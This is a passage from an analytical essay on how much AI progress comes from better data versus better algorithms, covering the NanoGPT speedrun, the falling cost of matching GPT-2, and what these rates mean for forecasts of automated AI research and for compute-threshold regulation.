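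In September 2026, Patel and Han tested the question directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. They took seven published training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025, and seven public text datasets from the same years. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, tuned the learning rates, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest to the newest data gave a gain of 12.0, and switching from the oldest to the newest recipe gave 3.7.

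Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the total gain and recipes for 34%. Most of the gain still comes from data, but the recipes' share is substantial.

The gains also overlap more than the piece suggests. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but the measured rate for both changes together, 1.57 times a year, compounds to about 15 over six years. The piece calls the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But that check used scores at a smaller budget, with one training run for each combination, and it doesn't show that the compute savings multiply.

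The choice of tests probably favours improvements in data, because the makers of recent collections train classifiers to pick out text that improves a model's performance, usually measured on tests like these. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse on these tests than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. That result would be surprising on a test of programming. Patel and Han make the same point, and add that other benchmarks would give very different numbers.

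The small scale of the test, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, may also favour data. Filtering tends to help small models more than large ones, while some changes to recipes help only in large runs or on long texts. A test this small also can't measure what Patel and Han argue is the main value of research on models, which is that it made bigger runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

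The best evidence that algorithms contributed to the gains comes from studies that hold the data fixed. Hernandez and Brown compared image classifiers on the same dataset, so better data can't explain the 44-fold gain they found. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on the same kind of web text and attribute 72% of their total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. They first estimated the total at 6,930-fold and later revised it to 3,360-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate from finished models is about 3.2 times the first figure and 6.5 times the second, which would leave little of the gain for better data to explain.

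That comparison is shaky because all three totals are extrapolations and cover slightly different years. The two whole-period studies also differ on how much the transformer contributed. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain, about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 72%. This is partly because Ho and colleagues' equation has the transformer reducing loss by a fixed percentage at every scale.

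The choice of years explains some of the remaining disagreement. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their test leaves out the largest algorithmic gain, the switch to transformers. The choice of measure also matters, because better data can teach a model to answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text. Progress measured by loss therefore tends to look like the result of better algorithms, and progress measured by benchmarks tends to look like the result of better data. The evidence favors data for pre-training since 2019, as judged by benchmarks, but the case for algorithms is much stronger over the whole period since 2012.

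The equation in the 2024 study assigns nearly all progress to data, 0.90 against 0.06 for model size. It can't show whether that progress came from better text or better use of the same text, because the data term, b, covers both. Ho also found that small changes to the fitting procedure could make the equation assign most of the progress to model size instead.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish between data and algorithms. A set of problems with checkable answers is data, but it was of little use until developers had a method for training models on it. That method required models that could already solve some of the problems, and this ability depended on their earlier training data. Millidge acknowledges that the two depend on each other and sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including Muon and new forms of attention at DeepSeek.

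### The compute that distillation leaves out

Some of the largest gains from data come from distilling a large model into a small one, because researchers usually record only the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a Google language model, with about 3% of the compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain.

But somebody had to train BERT first, so the total for both models is 103 units, and there is no saving. If ten small models learn from the same large one and its 100 units are divided equally among them, each accounts for 13 units, and the gain is 7.7-fold. All three calculations are correct for some purpose. A company that can already use the large model's outputs needs only 3 units to catch up, whereas a company trying to reach that level for the first time needs the full 100.

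*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models for this reason. But researchers can exclude only the models they know are distilled, and developers don't always disclose this. For instance, Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. Training a smaller model on text written by a large one raises the same problem, since the smaller model's total seldom includes the compute used to generate that text.

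Hidden help of this kind may explain part of the "secret sauce". Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and high-quality datasets among the things that could make a developer efficient. Microsoft's estimated efficiency was 61 times that of small developers, and its Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic text. If larger models wrote much of that text, counting their compute too would reduce Microsoft's advantage.

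Distillation affects the price estimates even more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts that running costs have fallen about threefold a year but credits most of the fall to small models that learn from ever better large ones. Developers can also cut running costs by training a smaller model on far more text. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut made this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of a given score can therefore fall quickly while the training compute needed to reach it rises.

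## What repeated training of GPT-2 shows

Estimates from finished models are uncertain partly because developers train each large model once and seldom publish what each change contributed. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, is an exception. Other people have since retrained it many times and recorded the resources training required before and after each change, so we know both the gain from each change and the total gain.

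### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other contributors published code that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to get the same result faster, started from that run. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the contest's rules and early records. The rules fix the chips, the stream of training text (from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages) and the target, a validation loss of 3.28. Contestants can change almost anything else. Loss varies a little from run to run, so they have to repeat their runs until they can show, at the 1% significance level, that the average meets the target.

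METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The record later fell to 39.9 seconds, or 68-fold. On 28 October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a run of 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster than the original. These are the largest single steps:

| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
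|---|---|---|---|
| Hints from a table of which tokens usually follow which (October 2026) | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95× |
| A bundle including a large lookup table, a shallower network and more 8-bit arithmetic (2026) | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69× |
| Several changes to the network's design (October 2024) | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47× |
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding (June 2024) | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43× |
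| A new attention library, used with much longer texts (November 2024) | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43× |

Most records are far smaller. Between the 21st record, which takes 180.8 seconds with current software, and the bundle in the second row, contestants set 70 records in a row. Together they made training 2.7 times faster, an average of 1.4% each, and the best of them gained 9%. Seven consecutive records from that stretch, starting from 112.7 seconds, show how the gains build up:

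| Change | Time after | Speedup from this record | Speedup so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads work in pairs | 109.2 s | 1.032× | 1.032× |
| Faster kernel for one layer | 106.9 s | 1.022× | 1.054× |
| Faster kernel for calculating the loss | 105.9 s | 1.009× | 1.064× |
| Simpler code for updating parameters | 104.9 s | 1.010× | 1.074× |
| Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 99.3 s | 1.056× | 1.135× |
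| Separate tables for separate layers | 99.0 s | 1.003× | 1.138× |
| Better starting values for attention | 97.8 s | 1.012× | 1.152× |

These speedups multiply exactly, even where the ideas overlap, because each contestant starts from the previous record.

The speedup from a single record can still be a poor measure of an idea's value. Muon, the newer method for adjusting parameters, made training 1.26 times faster when it first appeared. Two later records improved Muon and spread its extra work across the chips, raising the combined speedup to 1.63 times. In a separate test in *modded nanogpt remixed*, a tuned transformer took 10 minutes 15 seconds to train with Adam, the older method, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a similar speedup of 1.68 times.

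*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set one small record. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. Their starting code took 80.4 seconds on their chips and reached an average loss of 3.2794. Cutting 30 of its 1,440 scheduled training steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, which missed the target. They then added a small correction to attention, which lowered the loss enough for the shorter run to meet the target. The correction took 1.09 seconds to compute, so the net gain was 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%.

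In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% reduction in time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, another halving would cost about $170,000. But such an average predicts the next record poorly, since a single entry in October cut the time by 83%.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

Hans Gundlach, who led the study of scale-dependent gains, analysed the speedrun in March 2026 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He had two AI tools, Claude and Codex, estimate how many FLOPs each record-setting run used. By these estimates, nearly all of the roughly 30-fold speedup came from using fewer FLOPs. Other software gains, such as better use of the chips, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

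The contest's figures support this. By early 2025, training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, and the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. If each token had needed the same number of FLOPs throughout, everything else would have contributed a factor of 1.1.

A factor of 1.1 seems low for a contest in which so many records came from faster kernels and better communication between chips. One possible reason is that these speedups offset the slowdown from other additions, such as the students' correction. Another is that the 2024 code already used FlashAttention and other efficient kernels, so most of the easy software gains had happened before the contest began. The factor of 1.1 therefore doesn't measure the gain over the whole period since 2019.

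Gundlach estimates an improvement of about 1.6 times a year by spreading the 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, although the contest had run for less than two. A 31-fold speedup over the contest's 22 months works out at 6.5 times a year. The longer period is defensible because the starting design dated from 2019 and much of the early progress came from applying methods that researchers had published since. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. But each big record changes a seven-year average a lot. Applying Gundlach's calculation to running time gives 1.8 times a year for the 39.9-second record and 2.4 for the 6.7-second run.

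The contest's speedup also looks larger because it is measured from a slow 45-minute starting point. The tuned transformer that took 10 minutes 15 seconds used Adam and a standard design, but was already 4.4 times faster than the original code. Measured from that transformer, the gain up to March 2026 is about 7-fold instead of 31-fold. The 7-fold figure may understate progress since 2019, because a developer then would not have known all the settings and components that are standard now.

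METR also compares two estimates of the full gain since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates 707-fold on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimates about 75-fold in cost. They agree that FLOP efficiency improved 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years, so nearly all of their disagreement must be about how much faster the operations run. Whitfill's total leaves a factor of about 20 for that, and Gundlach's leaves 2 or 3. Whitfill's figure includes gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Running old code on modern chips counts some of the benefit of newer hardware as better software, as with old solvers on new computers.

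### From $43,000 to $73

The speedrun holds the hardware and the text fixed, but the cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen because both improved. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot, could match the largest GPT-2 for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which would have cost $43,008 at $8 per device-hour. Nanochat needed 3.04 hours on eight H100s and scored slightly higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 per year. Many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun.

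In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down. Gundlach did a similar exercise for an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 for $672 in 2024:

| Factor | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 10× | A general trend (Byrnes); rental prices and peak speeds (Gundlach) |
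| Better learning algorithm | 5× | – | Byrnes's judgement, partly from ablations |
| Better data, or better use of it | 8× | 3× | Byrnes's judgement; token counts, one of them uncertain (Gundlach) |
| Other software gains | 2.5× | 2.25× | Byrnes's judgement; whatever remained (Gundlach) |
| Total | 600× | about 70× | Reported costs |

Byrnes's factors had to multiply to 600, because he was checking whether his view of algorithmic progress could fit nanochat's cost. He says that he didn't examine the details. Only the hardware factor comes from an outside estimate, growth of 30% a year, which compounds to 6.3 over seven years. The other three factors would fit just as well if they were 3, 10 and 3.3.

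Gundlach calculates his last factor, other software gains, from the cost reduction that hardware and FLOPs don't explain. He starts from $50,000, divides by 10 for hardware and by 3 for FLOPs, and gets $1,666. The replication actually cost $672. Dividing $1,666 by $672 gives 2.5, or 2.1 if the starting cost is $43,000, and Gundlach reports 2.25.

The hardware factor of 10 is probably too high. Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, but in 16-bit arithmetic the chip can reach that only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. The peak for ordinary 16-bit training is about 990 trillion. Gundlach's prices are $3.44 an hour for an H100 and $8 an hour for a TPU device with a peak of 420 trillion. At those prices, the corrected peak means hardware became 5.5 times cheaper, close to Byrnes's factor of 6, which raises the remainder for software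 to about 4.

Utilisation provides a check on that remainder. Gundlach assumes that GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, which would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for 1.5 billion parameters by the 6ND rule. OpenAI's devices could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in that week, so they ran at 11% utilisation. The 2024 replication used just under 30 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Its $672 would buy 195 hours on one H100, which could perform up to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in that time, so its utilisation was 39%. Better utilisation therefore contributed a factor of about 3.5, slightly less than 4 because the token count fell by a factor of 3.3 rather than 3.

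All of this depends on how many times GPT-2 read its training text, which OpenAI never published. The text contained roughly 11 billion tokens, and Gundlach assumes about 10 passes. Other estimates are 12, 20 and even 100. A hundred passes would have required 118% of the devices' peak speed, so that one is impossible. Gundlach rejects 20 because it would leave a factor below 1 for software, but that problem goes away with the lower hardware figure:

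| Passes through the text | FLOP saving by 2024 | Utilisation in 2019 | Gain from utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 3.3× | 11% | 3.5× |
| 20 | 7.1× | 24% | 1.6× |

The product is between 11 and 12 either way. A reader of Byrnes's post doubted that software gains were large, because TPUs tend to run at high utilisation. If so, the second row would be more likely. Nobody can determine the split without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

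The gain since 2024 is easier to measure. The 2024 replication used about 195 hours of H100 time and nanochat used about 24, an 8-fold reduction on the same kind of chip. Both trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, so better data explains little of the gain. The comparison is approximate because the 2024 replication had to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, while nanochat had to match it on CORE.

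Avoiding repeated data may matter as much as improving its quality. A model learns less from training on the same pages ten times than from training once on ten times as many pages. Gundlach therefore thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with a larger dataset of the same quality, and he guesses that quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4. The saving also depends on the model. Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, which is a 10-fold saving if OpenAI trained every size on 100 billion. Multiplying that by the speedrun's 30-fold gain would give a 300-fold gain, or about 2.2 times a year.

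### One target and one size

Gundlach notes that the speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year almost matches the 1.58 that his earlier study implies for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The match is weaker than it looks, because the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while GPT-2 was a transformer from the start. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the study implies a total gain of 2.85-fold, compared with nearly 7-fold at the speedrun's rate. Gundlach suspects that the study missed some innovations and that contestants tuned their code too closely to the benchmark.

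There is good evidence of such tuning. The Yale students found that the last 200 steps almost entirely determined whether a run met the target, and that earlier contestants had adjusted those steps by hand. Several record-setting runs also changed how the model makes predictions during the final test. One of these changes rules out tokens that could not come next, which lowers the measured loss without any further training.

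Brunborg's hints are the most extreme case. Brunborg used the chips' mostly idle host computers to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. This is a legitimate and clever way to predict web text, and most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases. But the table covers about 50 times as many tokens as the early-2025 record trained on, and a model that looks up likely continuations may not be 6 times more efficient to train for tasks where the answer isn't in the table.

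Timing rules matter more as runs get shorter. In early 2025 the code needed about five minutes of preparation the first time it ran, which the official time excluded. That preparation was less than twice as long as a 3-minute run, but would be seven times as long as a 40-second one. Ecosyste.ms records that the organisers banned a setting that saved 3 seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

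The contest can also miss improvements that would help elsewhere. The students tried four newer methods for adjusting parameters and all failed, probably because these methods need more than 1,500 steps to become effective. A developer training a model for hundreds of thousands of steps might find them useful. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* warns that some of the 2025 gains may not carry over to larger models, and the organisers say the same of tricks that impose extra structure on the network.

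Some gains carry over to larger models. The developers of two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. In October 2024 the contest's organisers scaled their code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication at the same prices. That is a 2.5-fold gain, whereas the same code trained the smallest model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. Gundlach also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model.

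None of these tests can show how much an improvement would help in a frontier run. The main contest limits models to about 124 million active parameters per token and fixes the loss they must reach, so contestants can use a better method only to finish sooner. A developer with a large budget would use it to train a bigger model on more text, where any gain that grows with scale would be larger. Training the largest GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOPs in 2019, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs in 2026.

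## What forecasts do with the estimated rate

Forecasters usually multiply a rate of algorithmic progress by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in effective compute. They then ask how capable a model with that much effective compute would be. If developers stopped adding chips, effective compute would grow only through better methods, so the forecast would depend entirely on the estimated rate. The table compares three rates over three years: 1.6 times a year (Gundlach's figure for GPT-2), 3 times (a common estimate) and 10 times (Anson Ho's guess).

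| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute, no new chips | Growth if physical compute also rises 4-fold a year | Rise in capability index, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.1× | 262× | 9 points |
| 3× | 27× | 1,728× | 21 points |
| 10× | 1,000× | 64,000× | 45 points |

The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Without new chips, three years at the slowest rate would bring a little over half that improvement, and three years at the fastest rate would bring almost three times as much.

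We can't tell from recent growth in the index which rate is right. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in effective compute, that is about 8.6-fold growth a year. If physical training compute kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, as it has since 2010, better methods contributed only a factor of about 2. But Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that models had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If so, better methods contributed most of the 8.6-fold growth.

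### The software feedback loop

The rate may also change, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. Better methods let the same chips do more research, and that research produces still better methods. If this loop keeps speeding up progress without more chips or human researchers, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

Improvements also tend to get harder to find, which slows the loop. Forecasters summarise the balance in one number, r, the returns to research. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and the threshold for an explosion is r = 1.

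Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles how much research they do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and r is 0.5, the next two take 12 and 24 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about 20 months. Something would stop real progress before then, but progress could speed up a great deal first.

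Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates r with both tripling each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress matters most in this calculation. If effort still triples each year, efficiency growth of 10 times a year gives an r of ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and growth of 1.6 times a year gives 0.43.

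AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the paper also asks how much more research gets done when models improve. For a self-sustaining acceleration,

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

| Algorithmic progress per year | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.43 | about 40% |
| 3× | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | about 7% |

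Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. That is 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper compares this with the 15% threshold and concludes that progress is not yet self-sustaining. But if the true rate is 10 times a year, the threshold is 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from researchers' own estimates. A twofold increase would average only 4% per point, below all three thresholds. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, so the average over 16 points may be lower than the current effect.

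Ho argues that replacing the usual rate of 3 with 10 should raise estimates of r several-fold. By the formula above, the change roughly doubles r, and even that may be too large an increase. The rate of 10 includes recent progress in post-training, while the figure for growth in research effort comes mostly from earlier years. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has also been growing faster, faster progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns.

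Tadepalli argues that a single returns parameter obscures the difference between capability gains, which let models do more kinds of research, and efficiency gains, which let them do the same research with less compute. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people hold up progress, while with capability gains alone, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

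An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model. But the rate in the model is for progress in the efficiency of running AI researchers, and much of the evidence Tadepalli uses for it concerns training.

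### What to expect without more compute

Scale-dependent gains make part of the measured progress depend on having more chips. Most estimates of r credit all of that progress to research, so Ho thinks they are too high. His other correction has the opposite effect, and he can't say precisely which is larger. On balance, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

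An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how progress could stall. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

and the appendix compares it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. As A rises from 10 to 100, C rises from 1,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. If A then rises to 1,000, C reaches 100,000 under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the alternative. In that case, the better algorithms become useful only when developers add compute. For example, doubling T to 200 raises C to 40,000.

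Past progress may have depended on scale only because researchers were looking for methods that work at large scale. A company whose budget is growing rapidly has little reason to optimize for a small one. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing research, might concentrate on methods for smaller runs. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this idea some support, since its contestants greatly reduced the FLOPs needed to reach a small, fixed target.

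To measure the effect of scale on the historical rate, Forethought uses the original totals from Gundlach and colleagues. It finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training runs grew as they actually did, and about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The second rate, a 1.9-fold gain per year, may still be too high because Forethought spreads the gain over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' own rate at that scale, a 1.58-fold gain per year, covers 2012 to 2023 and implies a doubling every 18 months. Most of the gain at constant compute also came from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again.

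Forethought also explains why scale dependence could raise a forecast. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, past discoveries are weak evidence of how many remain to be found at higher levels. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOPs might draw on many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. Good methods would also be easier to recognise. In 2026, for example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat a well-tuned LSTM in a large run.

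Measurements support the argument for a lower forecast, though they come from small models. The argument for a higher forecast is mostly a reason to be less certain, since nobody knows what methods larger runs would make worthwhile. It also depends on developers adding a great deal of compute before the explosion starts, so it doesn't help much with a forecast for today's chips.

### Bottlenecks in research

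Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differed widely between types of work:

| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
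| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports agents' success rates in broader categories, which were 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for work on research infrastructure.

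Agents' success rate differs from the speedup they give a team. If agents did 46% of a team's work, gave no help with the rest, and took no human time to use, the team would work at most 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. If giving instructions and checking results took 10% of the original time, the speedup would fall to 1/0.64, or 1.56. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement since March.

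It could also be larger, because agents can help with tasks they don't finish, and researchers can run several at once. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. If output were proportional to compute, losing 30% of compute would cancel a speedup of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The same calculation for staff gives 1.67. Output probably rises less than proportionally with either, which would make the implied speedups smaller.

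The two answers also suggest that researchers would rather give up colleagues than compute. Agents can write the code for an experiment, but running it still requires chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes compute as a potential constraint that could become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

Similar bottlenecks have appeared at Anthropic. Once AI began writing most of the company's code, people could not review it fast enough, a problem Anthropic attributes to Amdahl's law. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

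Anthropic's speedups get smaller as they cover more of the work. In a test, its model made a small training program 52 times faster. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Researchers estimated in March that AI had about quadrupled their output. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These figures measure different things on different dates, but they fall in the order Amdahl's law predicts.

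### Whether AI can do the remaining work

These bottlenecks last only as long as people have to do the slow steps. For example, Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

Judgement about what to try next may be harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest a better next step. A separate model compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the test doesn't show that they generally choose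 better than researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes what happens if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training requires two steps, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Their costs add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both steps start at 2, A is 1. Making the second step 10 times as efficient raises A to 1.82, and no further improvement to that step can raise it above 2. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI also starts improving the first step.

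Some evidence suggests that agents' progress levels off in this way. When METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents made cheap improvements early on, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' returns fell more slowly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over the remaining research soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

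The group's earlier forecasts estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to replace human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favour a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts 1 from the speedup and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. A rise in the speedup from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and a rise from 2 to 3 is another.

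METR's estimate for Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues convert it to a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research needs compute as well as labour. If compute and labour contributed equally and combined as a geometric mean, labour would have to become 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive.

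They used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported speedups of labour | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per capability-index point | July or December 2027 |
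| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement offers limited reassurance because the methods share assumptions and rely heavily on recent data from one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, if AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it would multiply the pace by about 1.2 instead of 1.7. The group's model also gives a later date when its runs have to match an AI-driven acceleration of only 1.2 in May.

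Other writers are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should predict earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied. That is a good reason not to assume that ordinary work follows benchmark trends, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, which is about the pace of progress at Anthropic, a company Naam has little data on.

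### Compute thresholds

The rate at fixed compute also matters for laws that limit the size of training runs. As methods improve, developers can train a more capable model within the same limit, so regulators have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites rates from 3x to 60x per year and warns that continued progress could eventually make such limits unworkable.

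One proposal would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs. If efficiency improves threefold each year, regulators would have to lower that cap to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to compensate. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for constant compute, the cap would only need to fall to about 4 × 10²². If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the cap would have to fall to about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, roughly what a single H100 chip can perform in one second. That is hard to believe, and the 60-fold figure comes from years when the largest training runs were still growing.

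Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than previous estimates suggest, and that the case for also restricting research is weaker. However, a lasting cap would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, so progress under the cap could be faster than the historical rate at fixed compute.
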